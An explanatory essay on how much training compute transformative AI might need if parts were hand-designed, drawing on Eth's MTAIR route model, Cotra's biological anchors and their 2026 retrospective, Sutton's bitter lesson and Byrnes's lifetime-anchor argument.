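# How much compute transformative AI would need if parts of it were designed by hand

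## What is being estimated, and what counts as a hybrid design

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One common way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, then work out when somebody could afford them. Most of these estimates assume that the system learns nearly everything from data. But people could also write parts of it themselves, such as rules, a search procedure, some built-in concepts, a learning algorithm copied from the brain, or software that controls what a general model does next. A hybrid design is a system in which written and learned parts both do a substantial share of the work. It might need far less computation than one that learns nearly everything, or it might need more.

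Rough growth figures from Daniel Eth's *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021) give a sense of the size of change involved. The world economy doubled perhaps eight times between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or about once every 1,200 years. Eth assumes it has grown 3 percent a year since then, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Nobody can test a machine for its effect on history, so forecasters use a stand-in. Eth uses "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do. That includes the work of managers, scientists and startup founders, so good exam results would not be enough.

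### Counting computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Multiplying two lists of a thousand numbers item by item and adding up the results takes 1,999 FLOP. Calculations like this take up most of a neural network's running time. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Training compute is the computation a developer does once to produce a learned system, and running compute is the computation needed each time someone uses it. *Brain Inspired AGI and the Lifetime Anchor*, by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, discusses a calculation that can be used to estimate both. It multiplies an estimate of the brain's processing rate, 10^15 FLOP/s, by the time from birth to adulthood, about 10^9 seconds (thirty years), to get 10^24 FLOP for training. At the same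 rate, one more hour of adult thought would take 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 300,000 times less. For comparison, 10^24 FLOP cost around $10 million in 2019, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 to train. Forecasters call an estimate that starts from a biological quantity a biological anchor.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In the simplest form the error is proportional to C^−α, where C is training compute and α is the scaling exponent. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an improvement of 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. (Many fitted laws add a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the formula then describes only the error above the floor.)

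Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer operations. If a new training method needs only a quarter of the operations for the same result, a run of 10^24 FLOP with that method counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

### From learned to written

A system can be specified by hand to varying degrees. A developer who trains an ordinary neural network still chooses its architecture, including how many layers it has and how they connect, and the rule that adjusts the connection strengths, or weights. These choices fit in a short program. Training then sets the weights, which determine the network's behaviour, and the trained network is far more complicated than the code that produced it.

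The designer contributes somewhat more when the architecture has a symmetry built into it. If a layer turns one image of 100 by 100 pixels into another, and every input pixel connects to every output pixel, it has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the whole image. The filter is often three pixels by three, which gives the layer only nine weights. The design also guarantees that, except at the edges, shifting the input shifts the output to match, a property called equivariance. The designer has built in the assumption that a cat on the left of an image is the same sort of thing as a cat on the right, but the network still has to learn what a cat looks like.

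People write a reward function to define success, and the system learns how to achieve it. In Go, the function can be as simple as one point for a win and minus one for a loss, but reward functions can also be much more complex. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, proposes that evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, each training part of the cortex in something the animal needs to know. If so, a system that learns as people do might need a long list of carefully written goals, even if everything else in it were learned.

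Search procedures do part of a system's reasoning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a hand-written procedure that looks ahead through moves and replies with a learned network that evaluates positions and suggests which moves to explore. The search assesses positions better than the network does alone, so the training process repeatedly fits the network to the search's assessments.

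Tools and scaffolds are hand-written software built around a model that can already do many things. To solve a visual puzzle, for instance, a scaffold might prompt a language model to write many short programs, run each one, and discard those that fail on the worked examples. The hand-written part can be temporary. A developer could train the model on records of these sessions until it solved such puzzles without running any program, and the finished system would then look purely learned.

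Explicit rules lie at the far end. A payroll program, for example, learns nothing. EMPA, a program that learns simple video games, starts with 14 possible interactions between objects already coded, along with the existence of walls and which object is the player. It only has to learn which of those interactions hold in a given game. It also reads the state of the game directly, whereas the neural networks in the same comparison had to learn from pixels.

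The ordering is loose, since an elaborate scaffold can fix more of a system's behaviour than a handful of rules, but it is enough to show that no working system is purely learned. Even large language models, the usual example of learning from raw data, depend on human knowledge that reaches them through their training data. Anna Rogers argues in *The Human Knowledge Loophole in the 'Bitter Lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) that warnings against building in human knowledge cover what researchers put into the system but not the handcrafted resources they train it on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues similarly that people who use learned systems still put their own intelligence into them, in a different place and form. Labels can also make a system seem more purely learned than it is. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep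 learning, gives the example of a neural network for symbolic integration that depended heavily on conventional symbolic software.

"Purely learned" is shorthand for a standard architecture trained by a general method on a great deal of data, with little knowledge of the subject built in. The useful question is how much compute people would save by specifying more of the system by hand.

### The model that posed the question

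The question in this form comes from a project to map the whole argument over AI risk, which David Manheim introduces in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021). The project arranges the disputed hypotheses in a diagram and converts the diagram into software, so that people can enter their own probabilities. Eth wrote the part on routes to high-level machine intelligence with Manheim and seven others. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022 and describes an initial software implementation.

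The seven routes in Eth's part of the model are deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, "hybrid statistical-symbolic AI", designs based on cognitive science, brain emulation, systems that borrow the brain's low-level processes, and a catch-all for methods nobody has thought of yet. In general, a route succeeds once it has enough hardware and suitable software. The hardware available in a given year is a project's likely budget divided by the price of computation. For deep learning, the model takes a weighted mix of five estimates of the hardware needed, most of them biological anchors, and adjusts it for expected progress in algorithms.

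For the hybrid route, Eth takes the deep learning requirement and modifies it with a factor for hybrid methods "requiring more/less compute". The post gives the factor no value, and the wording leaves open even whether it is above or below one. (The cognitive-science route gets different treatment. Its hardware requirement comes from the brain-lifetime estimate, on the grounds that it imitates human learning more closely.)

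The hybrid factor should count only what hand specification adds, because the deep learning figure already includes the algorithmic progress that forecasters expect, and putting that progress into the factor would count it twice. The hybrid estimate also inherits all the uncertainty of the deep learning figure. Say the deep learning requirement is 10^30 FLOP, give or take two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the hybrid factor is one tenth, give or take one order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the hybrid requirement is 10^29 FLOP, give or take √(4 + 1), or about 2.2, orders of magnitude. A tenfold reduction in compute would save a lot of money, but it is well within the uncertainty of the deep learning figure.

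Besides enough compute, the hybrid route needs someone to write the software. Eth is unsure how to model this part and asks readers for suggestions. For now, the model treats success as more likely if intelligence is easy to improve near the human level, and as less likely the more one accepts the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

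The forecast date is then the date when the first route succeeds. A hybrid factor below one brings the forecast forward only if the hand-written software is ready before deep learning has the hardware and data it needs. The hybrid route can still come first with a factor above one if something other than compute holds deep learning back. For example, the model's deep learning route also needs a suitable training environment, and such environments may be rare.

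Eth's post points out two opposite biases in the rule. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select a route whose estimate is too early, a version of what statisticians call the optimizer's curse. But each route's date depends on the last requirement to be met, and the estimate for that requirement is probably too late. The post corrects for neither bias and does not say which is larger.

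A toy case suggests that whether the estimated date is too early or too late depends on the number of routes. Suppose the true date of every requirement is 2050, and each estimate is independently either 2040 or 2060 with equal chance. A single route with two requirements then gets an average date of 2055, which is too late. With two such routes, the earlier one averages 2051, and with seven, the earliest averages about 2043, which is too early. But the errors in Eth's model are not independent. The hybrid requirement is a multiple of the deep learning requirement, so an overestimate of one is an overestimate of both. Seven routes therefore behave like a smaller number of independent routes, and the early bias should be milder than in the toy case.

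### Does "symbolic" mean "not scalable"?

In the comments under the post, Byrnes objected to one assumption behind the hybrid route. He wrote that people often treat "symbolic" as the opposite of "brute force", and so take the bitter lesson as evidence against anything symbolic. His counterexample was an algorithm that takes in a mass of unstructured data and explains it by building a giant probabilistic graphical model, which is a network of variables whose links show which variables depend on which, and how strongly. Byrnes would call this algorithm both symbolic and statistical, and he thought it was consistent with the bitter lesson because more data and compute would make it better. He acknowledged that symbols and handcrafted knowledge of a subject often go together in practice.

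Eth agreed, and argued that even a system with many handcrafted parts can be consistent with the bitter lesson. On his reading, the lesson is that among methods already in competition, the one that makes better use of extra compute will pull ahead. It doesn't imply that the crudest method will win, since a method that was never competitive may never become so. Eth also distinguished building in knowledge of a subject from building in certain general biases, which may keep helping as compute grows. He also wondered whether the lesson would still hold if the supply of compute levelled off, since the larger gains might then come from something other than compute.

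The literature mostly uses "hybrid" for systems that mix symbols and statistics. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) wants to join deep learning, which is good at classifying what it perceives, to symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) catalogues ways of combining data-driven and knowledge-driven components. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) even lists probabilistic graphical models among "traditional hybrid systems", which would make Byrnes's algorithm a hybrid even if it had learned every variable and link from data. For estimating compute, it is more useful to classify systems by whether their behaviour was written by hand or learned. By that test, Byrnes's algorithm is a learned system that stores its results as symbols, and a chess program with a hand-written search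 is a hybrid whether or not anyone calls the search symbolic.

### The hybrid factor

The hybrid factor, the number left blank in Eth's model, is the compute a hybrid design needs divided by the compute a purely learned design needs for the same ability. A factor of 0.1 means the hybrid needs a tenth as much compute, and a factor of 3 means it needs three times as much.

Comparing the compute that two designs need for the same ability is awkward, because most experiments hold compute fixed and compare scores. A scaling law can convert a difference in scores into a difference in compute. If a hybrid design has 10 percent lower error than a learned one at every level of compute, and the exponent is 0.05 as above, the hybrid matches the learned design's error with 0.9^20 of the compute, or about an eighth. With an exponent of 0.5, it would need 0.9^2 of the compute, a saving of only 19 percent.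 If the two designs have different exponents, the saving varies with the level of ability, so any figure holds only for the level at which it was measured.

Training and running each have their own factor, and a design can reduce the compute needed for one while increasing it for the other. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a circuit of around 30 neurons does nothing except send a wave of activity round and round. A programmer who understood the circuit could reduce the compute needed to run it by replacing a simulation of all 30 neurons and their connections with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. Search tends to have the opposite effect, since a small network that looks far ahead may take little compute to train but a lot to run.

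Suppose a learned system takes 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^12 for each answer, while a hybrid with a search procedure takes 10^23 to train and 10^14 for each answer. The training factor is 0.1 and the running factor is 100. The hybrid uses less compute in total up to about nine billion answers, and the learned system uses less after that. A forecast of when somebody could first build transformative AI depends mainly on the training factor. But a system that does most of an economy's mental work would pass nine billion answers very quickly, and from then on the running factor determines how much of that work it can do with the compute available.

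## The case for purely learned estimates

Most of the biological anchors in Eth's model go back to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux.

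She had in mind a single system that learns nearly everything by trial and error and then runs in many copies. Epoch AI, a research group that published a summary of the report in 2022, calls this an unusually brute-force route and suggests reading the resulting date as a soft upper bound, since somebody may find a route that needs less compute. The case for purely learned estimates can therefore hold even if hand design is useful, as long as hand design saves little compute beyond what ordinary progress in learning algorithms would save anyway, or arrives too late to matter.

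### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts with her median estimate of the brain's processing rate, 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplies this by ten because artificial networks may be less efficient than brains. The AI model in her estimate therefore performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

The next step is to estimate the model's size in parameters, which are mostly connection weights. In a typical network, each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network turns an input into an output. Cotra estimates that 0.1 to 10 such passes per second would keep up with human speech, reading and reaction times. Dividing 10^16 FLOP per second by the product of these two figures gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settles on a median of about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

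Bigger models need more training samples. Cotra estimates the number of samples as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants fitted to earlier training runs. Her central value for α is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the samples.

The last factor is the horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback arrives in under a second, with running a company, where it can take years. Cotra considers horizon lengths from one subjective second to 32 subjective years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude. The compute requirement rises in proportion to the horizon length.

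The whole formula is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and H is the horizon in subjective seconds. Take a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, and the value of 1,700 that Cotra uses for K in a worked example. Raising 3 × 10^14 to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 samples, about two for every parameter. If each sample lasts a year, the model needs 2 × 10^22 subjective seconds of experience. At 10^16 FLOP per second, that comes to 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

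Cotra's median for this case is 10^38. She multiplies whole probability distributions, so her medians don't quite match a product of central values, and the gap is wider at shorter horizons. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the calculation above gives 2 × 10^35, while her median is 3 × 10^34.

Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training rule, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples and is much less efficient. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas a human professional trains for a few years. She guesses that training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution tested animals' ability to learn over whole generations, so she takes months or years of experience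 per sample as the natural starting point for judging whether one learner is better than another.

### Six anchors

The neural network calculation gives three anchors, one for each range of horizons. Cotra adds three more that start from other biological quantities, and weights each by how likely she thinks it is to describe the training run that would work with the least compute.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight |
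|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per sample | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per sample | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per sample | 10^38 | 15% |
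| Evolution | All neural activity in the history of animals | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing by about a thousand. One reason is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative. She then rules out anything below the 10^23 FLOP that AlphaStar used and discounts values up to 10^27, since a company would probably have built such a valuable system already if it took so little compute. This raises the median from 10^27 to 10^28.

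The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any time and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, roughly the rate of a nematode worm, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the criticisms of this figure. One critic would add the compute needed to simulate the Earth molecule by molecule, which brings the total to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, based on the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

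The anchors also differ in how much the designers have to supply before training starts. They supply almost nothing under the evolution anchor, perhaps a few dozen randomly wired cells, but under the lifetime anchor they supply a system that learns as well as a newborn. Cotra notes that this could mean hard-coding intuitions about faces, physics and the structure of language. The anchors' median compute estimates are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which shows that a good enough starting point could in principle reduce the compute needed for training by far more than a factor of ten. The gap isn't a hybrid factor, though, because nobody knows how to write down what evolution provided, and training might find it instead.

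### Where hand design could enter

Hand design could reduce the number of parameters. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters. On a literal reading of the genome anchor, researchers would do something similar for general intelligence, writing an architecture in which 750 million parameters control 10^16 FLOP per second. Each parameter would control millions of operations per second, and Cotra calls this a substantial step from pure machine learning toward ordinary programming.

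She doubts that researchers could develop such a compact architecture soon. It would save so much money that they would probably be using one already if it were easy to find. They would also have to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good without that understanding, and there is little evidence that gradient descent could search such a compact space. She keeps the anchor mainly to guess how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

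She also offers a rough test. Suppose a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With ordinary scaling, training one in 2020 would have cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. If the cost depended only on the size of a mouse's genome, it would have been a few million dollars, and somebody should have succeeded. The test depends on her guess about how large the model must be, but it counts against the idea that a cheap, compact design was easy to find.

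A better learning rule would reduce the number of samples needed for training. Cotra thinks people are unlikely to write one that learns as efficiently as humans do, because gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient with data. She expects training to discover such a rule. Byrnes thinks people could write it, so he gives the lifetime anchor more weight.

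She is much more generous about the horizon. Developers can reward steps that look sensible now instead of waiting years for the outcome. They can also teach a model short steps of reasoning, chain the steps together in a large search, and train the model to reach the search's conclusions directly, as AlphaZero's developers did. Some skills learned over short periods may carry over to long ones without special effort. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 played at a high level with a training horizon of about two minutes, far shorter than a match, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

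Cotra thinks methods like these could plausibly cut the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, which is the main reason she gives her medium-horizon anchor the most weight. Her "purely learned" estimate therefore already includes a good deal of human design in how the model is trained. Applying a hybrid factor to it for using search during training risks counting the same saving twice.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is more open to the possibility of hand design. His *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a brute-force, expensive alternative to programming. With enough ingenuity, he writes, people might program a transformative system, or combine programming with training, and use far less computation than Cotra's method implies. He lists this among the reasons the forecast may place transformative AI too late, but doesn't estimate how much computation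 it would save.

### The bitter lesson

Cotra's doubts about hand design rest largely on what researchers had not managed by 2020. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a historical reason to expect hand design to keep falling short. He argues that researchers tend to work as though their available computation were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Built-in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but it later makes the system harder to scale, and a simpler method that can use all the new computation overtakes it.

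Chess is his first case. Many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions. In Go, researchers spent another two decades trying to use human knowledge and avoid search, before programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat the best players. In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s compared systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract with statistical models that did much more computation. The statistical models won, and deep learning later relied even more on computation and less on human knowledge. Computer vision researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks build in little beyond convolution and a few invariances, and perform much better.

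Sutton also argues, independently of the history, that the contents of a mind, such as its ideas about space, objects and other people, are far too complicated for anyone to write down. He concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering that complexity and leave out what people have already discovered.

Sutton's claim implies that the hybrid factor starts below one and rises as compute grows, until the hand-built part adds more compute than it saves. This is a stronger argument than saying that human knowledge doesn't help, because it accounts for the times when knowledge did help. But Sutton gives no rate, so his argument doesn't establish whether the factor passes one before or after somebody builds transformative AI. His cases also come from fields where success is easy to score and experience became easy to generate. For example, a Go program can play itself as many times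 as needed, whereas nobody can run a company a million times to see what works.

Deep Blue is an awkward example of the lesson because people wrote its search procedure and most of its method for judging positions. Sutton counts it as a win for general methods because search, like learning, improves with more computation. That fits Eth's view that a system with handcrafted parts can be consistent with the lesson.

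Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed convolution into the vision networks Sutton admired and had labelled the images, and that people usually had to design a new architecture for each new kind of problem. He was also sceptical about the supply of computation, because Moore's law was slowing and chip designers were compensating with special-purpose hardware for particular network structures, which takes more human analysis. Brooks argued that a fair comparison has to count everything that goes into a solution, including ingenuity and energy.

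Sutton and Brooks largely count different things as hand design. Sutton accepts convolution, and Brooks doesn't show that adding more knowledge of images would make a vision network better. Better chip design lowers the price of each operation but not the number of operations, so it would bring Cotra's date forward without reducing her FLOP requirement. Brooks's objection mainly confirms that no working system is purely learned.

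### How the forecast fared

Cotra needed three rates of change to turn a compute requirement into a date. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, with a cap on the total improvement. Her forecast gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050, with a median of 2052.

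Cotra based the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a familiar benchmark but nobody can yet measure progress on training such a model.

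She treated breakthroughs separately, as discoveries that would make an impossible or astronomically expensive project feasible. She gave a 10 percent chance that the requirement with 2020 algorithms lies above the evolution anchor. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, which she calls somewhat conservative.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened since, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. AI did improve as developers built larger data centres, the scaling laws mostly held, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. But effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected. Using Epoch AI figures that John Crox had assembled the year before, Alexander reports growth of 10.7 times a year, compared with her forecast of about 3.6. Over ten years, growth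 of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 370,000, and growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 20 billion.

Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference, measured on a logarithmic scale. They made compute about 3.0 times as effective each year, compared with an expected 1.3. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, through more spending, cheaper chips and longer training runs, while Cotra's figures imply that she expected about 2.8. The hardware slowdown Brooks worried about had therefore not yet held back the largest training runs.

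Cotra's decision to slow the image recognition trend explains only part of the error. Even without that slowdown, halving the compute needed every 16 months is an improvement of 1.7 times a year, well short of 3.0. Alexander attributes the rest to matching AlexNet being an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to her model, it gave a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

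That date doesn't confirm the anchors. By early 2026 events had tested the growth rates, but nobody had yet found out how much compute a transformative model needs. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training sample. If a model trained mostly on short-horizon problems can do hours of work, that is, if anything, evidence for her lower-compute anchors. The short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP was also far beyond any training run at the time.

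### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that one's total is almost useless for estimating the other's. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would find methods too different from those of 2020 to count as steady improvements on them. He gave few numbers, although *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post on the dispute, mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

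Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit for arguing that Cotra's date was too late because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Deep learning did succeed quickly, so Yudkowsky was right about the direction, even though no new paradigm had appeared. Alexander also thinks that some anchors were strange but that this made little practical difference, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

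A writer on the forum LessWrong objected to this defence in a reply to Alexander later that month. Averaging several estimates reduces random error if they all measure the same thing, the writer argued, but Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about which thing to measure. If the process that produced them also produced a calculation dominated by nematodes, a reader should trust the remaining guesses less. The writer compared this to an economist including both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens in a growth forecast, and said it wouldn't help to claim that the two cancel out.

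The reply is right about the averaging. A chain of rough guesses can still work when each one is nearly right. Five independent errors of a factor of two, for example, usually combine to a factor of about five. Cotra's horizon alone could be wrong by a factor of a million, and more careful estimates of the other terms would not fix that. But the main failure so far was in a rate of progress that people could measure, and better measurement largely fixed it. Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors may still be correct, but the record to early 2026 does not settle it.

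The reply also argues that there was a paradigm shift. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models compute for longer before answering, which is usually called test-time compute. The reply estimates that GPT-5 used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It credits the new method with much of the progress between the two models. Alexander calls the change a kink in the trend, too small to count as the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter under the reply agreed with Alexander, because running a model for long enough eventually costs more than hiring a person.

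The change exposes a gap in Cotra's formula, which has no term for the compute used to run a model. Hand-written search procedures and scaffolds also get better results by using more of this compute, so an estimate of the compute needed to train a purely learned system could miss much of what they contribute.

### What fast algorithmic progress shows

Brooks could fairly cite the faster progress in algorithms as support. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year and algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, they supplied about 46 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, nearly as much as new hardware, spending and longer training runs combined. Over five years, a factor of 3.0 a year compounds to about 240. Those gains came from research into better methods as well as from buying chips, so a forecaster who ignored human design would have missed nearly half of the growth.

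Sutton can also count this progress as support for his view, because he wanted researchers to invent general methods, and a better training method that leaves the system to learn its own behaviour is one. The progress also fit Cotra's framework as a multiplier on compute, and the framework held up better than her numerical estimate.

Her scepticism about hand-written learning rules rested partly on slow improvement in the past, but the figure also shows that compute efficiency improved quickly. A method can need fewer operations without needing fewer examples, though, so the gain doesn't show that anybody was close to writing a learner that needs as few examples as a person does.

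The missing hybrid factor can't be derived from a growth rate of 3.0, because that rate combines every kind of improvement. But faster progress does make it harder for any hybrid to keep its advantage. If a hybrid needs a tenth of the compute of today's learned systems, ordinary learners will catch up with it in a little over two years at a factor of 3.0 a year, compared with nearly nine years at the rate Cotra expected. The hybrid's learned parts can improve by using the same new algorithms, but its hand-written parts won't improve until someone rewrites them.

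## The case for a short human-written learning algorithm

Cotra expected training to discover a way of learning as efficient as a person's, because she doubted that people could write one. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thinks people could write a compact learning algorithm like the brain's, plus the innate drives that determine what it pursues, and let the system learn everything else. His starting figure is 10^24 FLOP, about one thirty-billionth of the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

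Byrnes set out the argument in 2021 in *Brain Inspired AGI and the Lifetime Anchor*, starting from four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which is a learning algorithm together with a procedure for drawing inferences from what it has learned.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and more than a new architecture for one.
3. People are capable of understanding it, though nobody does yet.
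4. Somebody will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, and no other route will have got there first.

He wrote that he didn't exactly believe these four assumptions, and he offered no evidence for them. When a commenter asked why they should be true, he replied that he was arguing only for what follows if they are. In that case, he thinks that once people understand the algorithm, they could plausibly be less than ten years from industrial systems that train it all the way to transformative AI, at a cost of under $10 million. By "plausibly" he meant a chance of more than about 25 percent, so even if all four assumptions are true, this outcome is worth taking seriously but not necessarily likely.

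### What people would write

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, as described in Asterisk. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum learn during the animal's life and produce little of use at birth. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly fixed, and supply reflexes and the signals that train the rest. He estimates that the learning parts make up more than 90 percent of the human brain. Their learning rule, the wiring between regions and settings such as how fast each region learns all come from the genes, so a programmer would have to write those as well as the steering part's drives.

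Birdsong shows how little an innate drive may need to specify. A young songbird is born with the urge to copy but learns the song itself from an older bird. It memorises the song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered version.

Human drives look harder to write down. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, yet the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the fixed part of the brain is about to do. A circuit that learns which thoughts tend to come before shame can then connect the innate reaction to ideas that played no part in its evolution. He suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each with its own innate signal. The list of drives might therefore be long even if the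 learning algorithm is short. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to this account but concedes that nobody has fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

Sutton's bitter lesson is a weak objection here because Byrnes, like Sutton, wants people to build in a method of discovery rather than knowledge. The algorithm might store what it learns as explicit symbols or programs, but people would not write them.

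### From a lifetime to a training run

Byrnes and Cotra both start from an estimate that a human brain does 10^24 FLOP during its upbringing (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds). Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected computers to be less efficient than brains. Byrnes thinks the multiplier should be well below one, at least after people have spent a few years making the code efficient.

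Cotra supported the factor of 1,000 partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Byrnes objects that this counts the same handicap twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is already what a computer would need to do a brain's work, so it includes the inefficiency of doing that work in silicon.

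He gives an example with electricity. If a computer does 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, simulating a brain takes 200 kilowatts, while a real brain takes about 20 watts. That is 10,000 times worse. Nobody would then multiply by another 1,000, on the grounds that human inventions are inefficient, and announce that the simulation needs 200 megawatts. (A commenter pointed out that graphics chips do about 1,000 times as many operations per joule as Byrnes had assumed. He accepted the correction, which shrinks the gap with the brain to about a factor of ten but doesn't affect the logic.)

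The objection works for hardware but not for software. The 10^15 figure estimates how much computation would be enough for someone with the right program. In 2020 nobody had that program, so Cotra needed some multiplier to account for its absence, and Byrnes can drop the multiplier only because he assumes the program exists. Still, some of her evidence was a poor guide to software. In a comment that Scott Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noted that her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, and solar panels compared with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same multiplier in 2000 or 2040, whatever the state of machine learning. GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of text is better evidence that existing methods waste experience, but it is evidence about deep networks, and Byrnes assumes a program that learns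 differently from them.

He argues by analogy for a multiplier below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It can also get the answer by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which means tracking thousands of components at every step. Simulating neurons that run a learning algorithm resembles the second method and has a multiplier of one by definition. Code that implements the algorithm directly should need much less compute.

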